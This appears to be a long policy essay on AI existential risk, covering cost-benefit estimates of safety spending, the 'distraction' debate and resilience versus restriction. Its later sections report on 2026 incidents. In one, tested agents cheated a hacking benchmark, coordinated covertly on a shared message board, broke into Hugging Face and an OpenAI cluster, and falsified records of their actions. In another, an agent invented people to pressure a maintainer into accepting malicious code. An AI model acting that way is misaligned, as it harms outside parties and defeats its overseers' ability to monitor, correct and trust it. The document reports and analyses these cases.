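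If the gradual route is real, some present harms are also early stages of an existential risk. Examples include surveillance that lets a government crush its opposition, which removes a means of correcting later mistakes, and synthetic media that leaves voters unable to agree on basic facts. Other harms fit less well. A hiring program that rejects qualified applicants because of their race wrongs them, and that is reason enough to fix it even if it never contributes to a collapse. Including every harm would also make the category useless for setting priorities. Still, the overlap complicates the distraction claim, since a grant to protect elections from AI-driven manipulation could count as money both for addressing present harms and for preventing an existential catastrophe.

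## How much priority a possible extinction deserves

To decide how much to spend on AI safety, a government needs to know, besides Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 percent, how far the spending would lower the risk, what that reduction is worth, and what else the money could do. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis, economists' standard method for such questions, for road safety and pollution rules. Applied to extinction, it justifies very large sums even without counting future generations, but only if the spending lowers the risk.

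### From a probability to a budget

The basic calculation compares a measure's cost with its benefit:

Benefit = Δp × N × V

Here Δp is the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of the disaster, N is the number of people the disaster would kill, and V is the value of a statistical life. V is not the price of any particular person. Economists work it out from what people pay to avoid small risks, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each give $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. That was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

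About 340 million people live in the United States. Lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, would therefore save 34,000 American lives on average across possible outcomes. A reduction a thousand times smaller would save 34.

| Reduction in risk | Expected American lives saved | Worth at $7 million a life | Worth at $11.8 million | Worth at $16.5 million |
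|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 34,000 | $238 billion | $401 billion | $561 billion |
| 0.00001 percentage points | 34 | $238 million | $401 million | $561 million |

At the middle official value of a life, a $10 billion programme would return about $40 per dollar spent if it had the larger effect, and about four cents if it had the smaller one. The official values differ by a factor of less than two and a half, but the two guesses about the effect differ by a factor of a thousand. Nobody could tell from experience which guess was right, because a world that survived would look the same either way.

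Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They propose that the United States spend less than $400 billion over ten years on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and suppose that this would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Since such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, the programme would save 181,500 Americans in expectation. At the lowest official value of a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that all the costs fall at the start and all the benefits arrive ten years later. Discounting the benefits by 7 percent a year still leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

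On those cautious assumptions, the programme would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. To defend their figure of 0.1, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand, and they think one in two hundred is more likely. Both figures are reasonable guesses, but the result depends more on the size of this risk reduction than on anything else.

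Their case is stronger for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, an estimate that doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. There is no similar record of AI disasters to draw on. AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the proposed spending, so the result for the whole package shows little about AI on its own. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. That seems achievable, but there is no data to confirm it.

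The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums. In 2020 Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a virus with a death rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as that. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He derives a rule for the share of national income, *s*, that people should spend on reducing the risk:

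*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

The extinction risk is δ, the effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. With deliberately low values of 1 percent for δ, 0.01 for η and 180 for *v*, it is worth spending about 1.8 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk.

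Jones's full model gives a higher figure. It assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of which could be removed by spending money, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero.

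### Why the effect of the money matters more than the stakes

In Jones's model, the best budget is zero in runs where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Spending is worthwhile only if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of the lives at stake, measured in years of GDP. With his main assumptions, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero, even though the possible outcome would still be extinction. Nobody has measured how much risk a year's GDP would remove, so Jones gave every value from 0 to 99 percent an equal chance. The proportion of runs with a best budget of zero partly reflects that choice.

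One percent of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year at the income Jones uses. Shulman and Thornley expected AI safety and governance to need at most $10 billion over a decade. The figures differ because Shulman and Thornley added up the cost of measures that people have already proposed, while Jones asked what it would be worth paying if spending could make AI safer. It is far from clear that anyone knows how to spend $290 billion a year on AI safety. This is the problem of tractability, or how much difference extra effort makes.

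Funding safety work can also increase the risk. Nielsen worries that alignment research speeds up dangerous capabilities. If so, Δp would be negative for some safety programmes, and the more lives are at stake, the stronger the reason not to fund them.

Uncertainty about the size of the risk causes a similar problem. Jones's model recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP if the chance of extinction is 1 percent and nothing if it is 0.1 percent. Expert judgement is not precise enough to distinguish between the two, as Carlsmith's unstable estimate shows. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that such probabilities are personal opinions collected by polling experts, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin toss by tossing the coin many times. They call the result false precision and argue that it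 appeals to decision-makers because it looks rigorous.

Writing an opinion as a percentage does not make it better founded. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk will still spend some amount on it, based on an estimate that nobody has stated or criticized. A better use of weak probabilities is to work backwards, as with the 1-in-65,000 figure above, and ask how small the effect would have to be before a programme stopped being worthwhile. Cheap programmes with several uses pass that test even under pessimistic assumptions, but expensive ones that would help only against a rogue superintelligence need much better evidence.

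### Adding future generations

Longtermists argue that extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all future lives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes a calculation by Bostrom, who imagines Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) would then be worth 100 million lives. By this calculation, almost nothing a government could do for people today would be worth as much.

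Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think this argument goes too far as a guide for democracies. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would soon remove it. They also think it would add little safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures partly duplicate earlier ones. If safer laboratories and early detection would each halve the risk of an engineered plague, whichever came second would remove only half as much risk as the first. They would leave it to longtermists to persuade voters to do more. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the distant future, that would pay for $1.65 billion of refuges annually.

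Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people matter as much as present ones, but he disputes the forecasts. To last a billion years, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of doing so requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 percent that many longtermists fear for this century. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds, because it refers to the total risk over all that time, most of which people alive today cannot influence.

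In another paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model to show what follows if the danger continues. Suppose that each century of human life has the value *v* and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity gets through this century, then the present century and everything after it are worth *v*/*r* on average. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* saves that future with probability *f* × *r*, so its value is

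*f* × *r* × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also means that the future they save will probably be short, and the two effects cancel out. If Bostrom's billion people faced a 20 percent risk in every century, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 50 lives instead of 100 million.

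The correction can reverse a funding decision. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion on protection against biological disasters. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Thorstad recalculated this with a total existential risk of 20 percent a century and got $7,100 to $20,000. When he also assumed that the programme would lower the risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000.

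Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. If humanity survives a few dangerous centuries and the risk of extinction then falls to 0.01 percent per century, it can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries, which makes preventing extinction now enormously valuable again. Thorstad finds little evidence for this "time of perils". People who expect a well-designed superintelligence to protect us from every later danger have a reason to believe in it, but their reason is a second forecast that is even harder to check than the forecast of disaster.

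Thorstad's objections do not affect the calculations for people now alive. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, 15.8 percent if it is 1 percent, and 23.2 percent if it is 2 percent. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous therefore has a stronger case arguing from the present generation's interests than from the distant future.

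### The distraction claim as a formal argument

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still take money or attention from something better. The distraction claim is about that kind of loss, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from articles and interviews as an argument with two premises:

1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
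2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.

Critics conclude that discussing existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives do dominate many policy debates, as they long have in tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks of their products. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputation suffers. In 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues also cite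 American measures on deepfakes and bias as evidence that politicians respond to present harms.

They also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported" but concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, people worried about bias might fund efforts to clean the data that companies use to train models, and people worried about superintelligence might consider those efforts useless.

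This is a fair verdict on the argument as they state it. However, a claim can lack support without being false, and some of their evidence is thin. Politicians passed laws on deepfakes, but that does not show how many they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nor does steady interest in AI ethics, which they infer partly from Google searches, show how much interest there would have been otherwise. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

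Critics do not need the first premise in this form either. Without relying on claims about hype or executives' motives, they could argue that legislators, funders and researchers have limited time and money, that treating extinction as a global priority gives it more of both, and that some of the increase is taken from work on present harms.

### The critics at their strongest

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues come closest to making this simpler argument. They write that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics cannot study every danger at once. They add that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can focus on a single subject. They object to ranking extinction by AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they do not want research on existential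 risk to stop, and they expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI, to help soon.

Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of infinite punishment makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely God is to exist. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every other problem. This is a good objection to some longtermist reasoning, but Shulman, Thornley and Jones count a finite number of deaths and still find that prevention justifies spending large sums. Richards and colleagues also observe that societies spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes. But astronomers have good reason to think such strikes are rare, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe is disputed.

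According to the essay, we can wait because we would see the danger coming. A superintelligence would need people to supply its chips and electricity until robots ran the whole economy, and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could persuade or deceive people into giving it what it needed, so the useful opportunities to intervene come before anyone builds one. If they are right, governments have to prepare while the danger still looks hypothetical.

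Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, distinguish importance from urgency. Writing on the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, they argued that other AI risks were as important as extinction and much more urgent. They thought a malicious person with AI's help would probably be able to do anything a rogue AI might do, and sooner. They also argued that if the executives who signed thought their next systems might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres, so most of them presumably thought the danger was some way off. That inference was reasonable in 2023, though competition gives even a frightened company a reason to continue, and the argument weakens as more researchers come to expect superintelligence soon. Urgency also depends on how long prevention takes, so a danger twenty years away is urgent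 if preventing it takes twenty-five.

Cost-benefit analysis can undervalue present harms. The formula at the start of this section counts only deaths. A hiring program that rejects applicants because of their race kills nobody, so preventing it has zero benefit in that formula. Economists can add other losses, and Shulman and Thornley give an American precedent in which the Justice Department, assessing a rule on access to buildings, counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. But Müller and Spielkamp hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights, whatever price people put on it. They call expected-value reasoning an "illusion of neutrality" because it favours harms that are easy to count. They also describe how rights violations can weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against serious threats, a process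 that resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

The rights objection is serious, and it applies to Jones as much as to longtermists. It does not show that extinction deserves less attention, since people who die lose their rights too. But it does mean that a government has to make a political decision about whether surveillance or extinction takes priority, because arithmetic cannot settle the question.

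How a profession defines itself can also shift attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that many researchers say AI safety is about preventing harm from AI, but in practice treat it as the study of catastrophes that future systems might cause. That narrower definition marginalizes or excludes work on algorithmic bias, privacy, misinformation, the use of artists' work without consent and the concentration of private power. The boundary affects what researchers read, whom they collaborate with, what funders support and whom politicians consult as safety experts. For example, someone who has spent ten years studying discrimination by face-recognition software may not be invited to a meeting on AI safety.

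Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as safety research, and that people should judge each project on its merits. They argue about which definition would be best and do not measure how much money or influence anyone has lost because of the narrow one. Still, they identify a form of distraction that Swoboda and colleagues did not test. A committee can be distracted by taking the word "safety" to mean catastrophe, even if no executive is dishonest and no voter is inattentive. A broader definition would let more people take part in these decisions, but they would still have to decide what to fund first.

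### Resilience or restriction

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, propose an approach for governments that do not know which forecast to believe. They argue that reducing uncertainty should itself be a major aim of policy, and that resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, should be the main defence against catastrophe. They warn that drastic measures to contain superintelligence would do great damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

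Kapoor and Narayanan develop the point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products. They consider a policy extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such a policy can be right but want stronger reasons for it than for an ordinary one.

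Their practical objection is that restricting access to AI would not work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The main techniques for building AI are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to license new models, ban the release of some of them and perhaps control what researchers publish. The restrictions would have to tighten as AI improved, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could make them all ineffective.

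A resilience strategy instead spreads defences across many places. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders gained more from them than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and power companies test their networks with AI, and to reward people who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biology and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These precautions work whether or not the attacker used AI. But they require legislatures and many separate agencies to cooperate, which the American federal government does badly. A president can impose some restrictions alone, which makes restrictions tempting.

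The case for resilience is strong when the threat is criminals, terrorists, accidents or the gradual weakening of institutions, but much weaker when it is a misaligned superintelligence. Humanity could not recover from extinction the way a hospital can restore its records after an attack, and a system that outclassed every human defender might overcome many defences as easily as one. Which policy looks better therefore depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe people expect.

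The two approaches can also work together. A delay of a few months is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that limiting access might help in the short run. They call Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use a restricted model to secure their software, important but insufficient. A critic on LessWrong, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, rejects their reasoning but thinks their policies may be correct. The critic argues that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, and favours stronger defences because AI is abnormal. Agreement between people who reason so differently is a good sign for a policy that has to work under uncertainty.

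Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, in a November 2026 essay. It will study whether AI can speed up its own improvement, how quickly people adopt it and what slows its effects. This puts their earlier advice about uncertainty into practice, but the findings could also weaken their position. If STABL found that the obstacles were disappearing quickly, there would be less time to build resilience and a stronger case for restricting access.

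People who are sceptical of restricting models can still support regulating companies. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that the argument against such restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* does not extend to laws against harms that AI does now, such as deepfakes, job losses and environmental damage.

### Measures that serve both concerns, and measures that force a choice

Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides of the normal-technology debate accept transparency requirements, audits, and safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they test a company's models in good faith. Incident reporting belongs on the same list, because a single legal duty could cover both a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself and a model that tried to escape its developers' control. Several years of reports would also show how often such incidents happen,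 which would give the probabilities in this debate a firmer basis. Richards and colleagues add that nearly everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

Lawmakers still have to choose which risks to address when they write the details of a law. A reporting rule that covers only the largest models will miss a small program that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. California's governor raised this objection when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. An audit that checks whether a model can help design a virus will not show whether it ranks women below men for the same job. Addressing both kinds of risk takes more money and different experts. Lazar and colleagues argue for starting with institutions that reduce present risks and can take on new ones as people learn more, partly because a government that cannot control today's systems is unlikely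 to control stronger ones.

The sharpest conflict is over releasing models for anyone to download. Someone who fears that an AI system will escape human control, or that terrorists will use one to make a plague, has good reason to support a ban on releasing the most capable models, because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. Richards and colleagues warn that such limits may hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model for bias without asking the company that made it, and small firms can build on it without paying a larger rival. As a compromise, a government could delay a release while defenders prepare, or ban only models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities. Both options give up some openness for some protection, and how much to give up depends on the same disputed probabilities.

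## What tests and incidents show about the danger

Most of Carlsmith's probabilities concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, but several steps in the extinction argument also have implications for present systems that people can check. In 2026, government testers and AI companies published a good deal of evidence, most of it about computer hacking.

| Premise | What present systems can show | What they cannot show |
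|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people | How fast models improve at tasks that bring power, such as hacking | Whether progress continues to superintelligence, and how soon |
| Training produces goals that nobody intended | Whether models pursue unintended aims now | What a much more capable system would want |
| AI systems seek access and resources against people's wishes | Whether models break rules to get them | Whether any system would try to take power from humanity |
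| The damage is too great to reverse | How much harm models have done, and how people stopped it | Whether people could stop a far stronger system |

### Capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of a hacking task by how long human experts need to complete it. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

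In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much harder simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of its research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median time was 15.4 hours rather than five, and the cost was $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

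AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. The network was small and had no real users, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

The Zero Energy results fit OpenAI's decision in September to give GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" rating for hacking. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that the rating means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without help. But in tests on real software and hardware, neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in the top category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent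 for Sol.

Carlsmith counts hacking among the sources of power, so these results support his premise about capability more directly than a high mathematics score would. The speed of progress also matters. Chess programs took decades to pass the best players, but models went from hacking a weakly defended network to hacking a hardened one in under eight months. Progress may not be as fast in other areas, since models can still solve advanced problems and fail at simpler ones. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists that unevenness among the report's findings.

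### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an independent account by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it.

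OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use only that flaw to retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents later discussed with one another.

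Some of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for other agents in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they tried to fool it.

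Several agents tried to find clues about the scorer in data held by Hugging Face. They collected login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, found previously unknown flaws in the company's software and, on 11 July, began running commands on its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. None of this work was necessary even for cheating, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, and the agents could have passed days earlier by handing it in.

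The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that they also broke into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, after many had stopped running. It disclosed the attack three days later and reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

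Other agents meanwhile gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate, and it disclosed its part in the attack two days later. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. Their repairs incidentally erased the messages, and testing resumed. OpenAI had also not applied the monitoring it used elsewhere. It later calculated that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

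Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, because they expected it to help the group's cheating and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent took part. At least a fifth of the agents studied considered falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent falsified them in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote in their reasoning that the target was the automated scorer, never people.

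These conclusions are less certain than their detail suggests. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the most important questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse.

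### Unintended goals

The clearest finding is that the agents pursued a high score in ways their developers did not want. The agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing unwatered tomatoes failed in the same way, but these agents were far more capable. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, and that training then reinforced it. In July, according to its list of research, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

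Cheating on a test does not mean that a system has a lasting goal of its own, and these agents' projects ended when their runs did. But a wish to pass the test does not fully explain their behavior. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and information for the group, and others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. OpenAI attributes this to agents adopting goals from one another. One researcher suggested a simpler explanation to Wijk and colleagues, which is that OpenAI may have trained its agents to cooperate in certain settings and they carried the habit over. Neither explanation requires a hidden plan, but in both, training produced an aim that nobody had chosen.

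The incident also bears on instrumental convergence, because agents with many different tasks sought the same things, such as credentials, internet access and administrator rights, which would be useful for almost any task. Thorstad wanted evidence that AI systems would pursue power, and would do so far enough to disempower humanity. The incident is good evidence that AI systems would pursue power, at least for these models under these conditions, but it provides no evidence that they would go as far as disempowering anyone.

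It does weaken the reassurance he took from GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours. The agents at OpenAI could also explain why breaking into another company was wrong, but most of them still did it. A break-in is much easier to excuse than mass murder, though, and the models' moral training had some effect, since some agents refused and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

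### Acting against instructions

The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the named flaw, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face disobeyed a clear rule. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a second, less clear case. In late July, AISI set seven models a hacking challenge and gave them internet access, with some safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

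In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had not prohibited deception either, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to infer that the challenge had no permitted solution. That mistake cannot fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not know to what extent the agents thought the events were part of a simulation.

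METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions break-ins at outside companies by Anthropic's agents as well as OpenAI's. Nobody can calculate from these reports how often such incidents happen in everyday use. The ten runs in 122, about 8 percent, came from a hacking exercise with safeguards off. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

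The best general review of such evidence, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), predates these incidents. More than 100 experts contributed to this synthesis of the science on general-purpose AI, which found that tests before release do not always predict how models behave afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) at its launch in February that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", referring to early signs of deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation. The summer's incidents added cases in which such behaviour affected companies and people.

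### From a security breach to extinction

Nobody died in any of these incidents, and the known damage was small. The agents at OpenAI fell far short of the conditions that RAND set for causing extinction. They did not aim to cause it, and they controlled no factories or weapons. They depended on OpenAI's computers, and most of the attack's coordinators disappeared when a large group of runs ended together. In AISI's case, an agent tried to meet another of RAND's conditions, winning people's help, but failed.

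The incidents come closer to a loss of control, though only a brief one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI stopped its agents once it knew about them, but by then the message board had been running for eleven days. An existential catastrophe would require a loss of control that people could never reverse, and no test of a current system can show whether that would happen.

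People who see the incident as an early form of the predicted failure emphasise the combination of conditions behind it. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, says researchers had long warned of three conditions that have now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The panel worries most that today's training methods can produce agents that form their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

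Sceptics blame the way people set up the tests. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a blog post about the AISI incident by the company Chaos Labs, argues that giving hacking agents internet access and relying on written instructions to contain them creates the conditions for misconduct. It adds that attention to such events has fed a "dystopian narrative". The criticism applies well to AISI, which deliberately gave its agents internet access, but less well to OpenAI, which tried to keep its agents offline. However, OpenAI also set impossible tasks, left safeguards off and missed warnings. Even the UN panel's default interpretation is that OpenAI neglected basic security.

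Human error explains how the agents got out, but not why so many joined an attack they had recognised as wrong. That came from their training, which people also designed and may be able to correct. The two readings therefore differ mainly over whether corrections will keep up as models become more capable. The large drop under ChatGPT's normal conditions suggests that ordinary safeguards are quite effective. But in September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. If such attempts kept becoming more frequent over several generations of models despite serious efforts to stop them, the sceptical reading would become hard to defend.

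The evidence matters most to Carlsmith's claim that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. He gave that claim a 40 percent probability, and someone who doubted it now has reason to give it a higher one. His next claim requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and nothing in 2026 came near that. The incident could lower his later probabilities, because he expected smaller accidents to make people more careful. OpenAI quarantined the research model, paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested new safeguards. Amodei cited the incident when he argued for slowing AI development. How much this caution reduces the risk depends on whether companies maintain it once their competitors have caught up.

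## What experts and the public say when asked

No test of current AI systems can give the probability of extinction, so people who want a number usually ask researchers. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that "doom" means extinction to some people but includes the collapse of civilisation for others, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

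Well-known estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has said 10 to 50 percent. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found an alignment non-profit, spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Yann LeCun, who shared Hinton's award and runs an AI company, says he isn't worried. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high".

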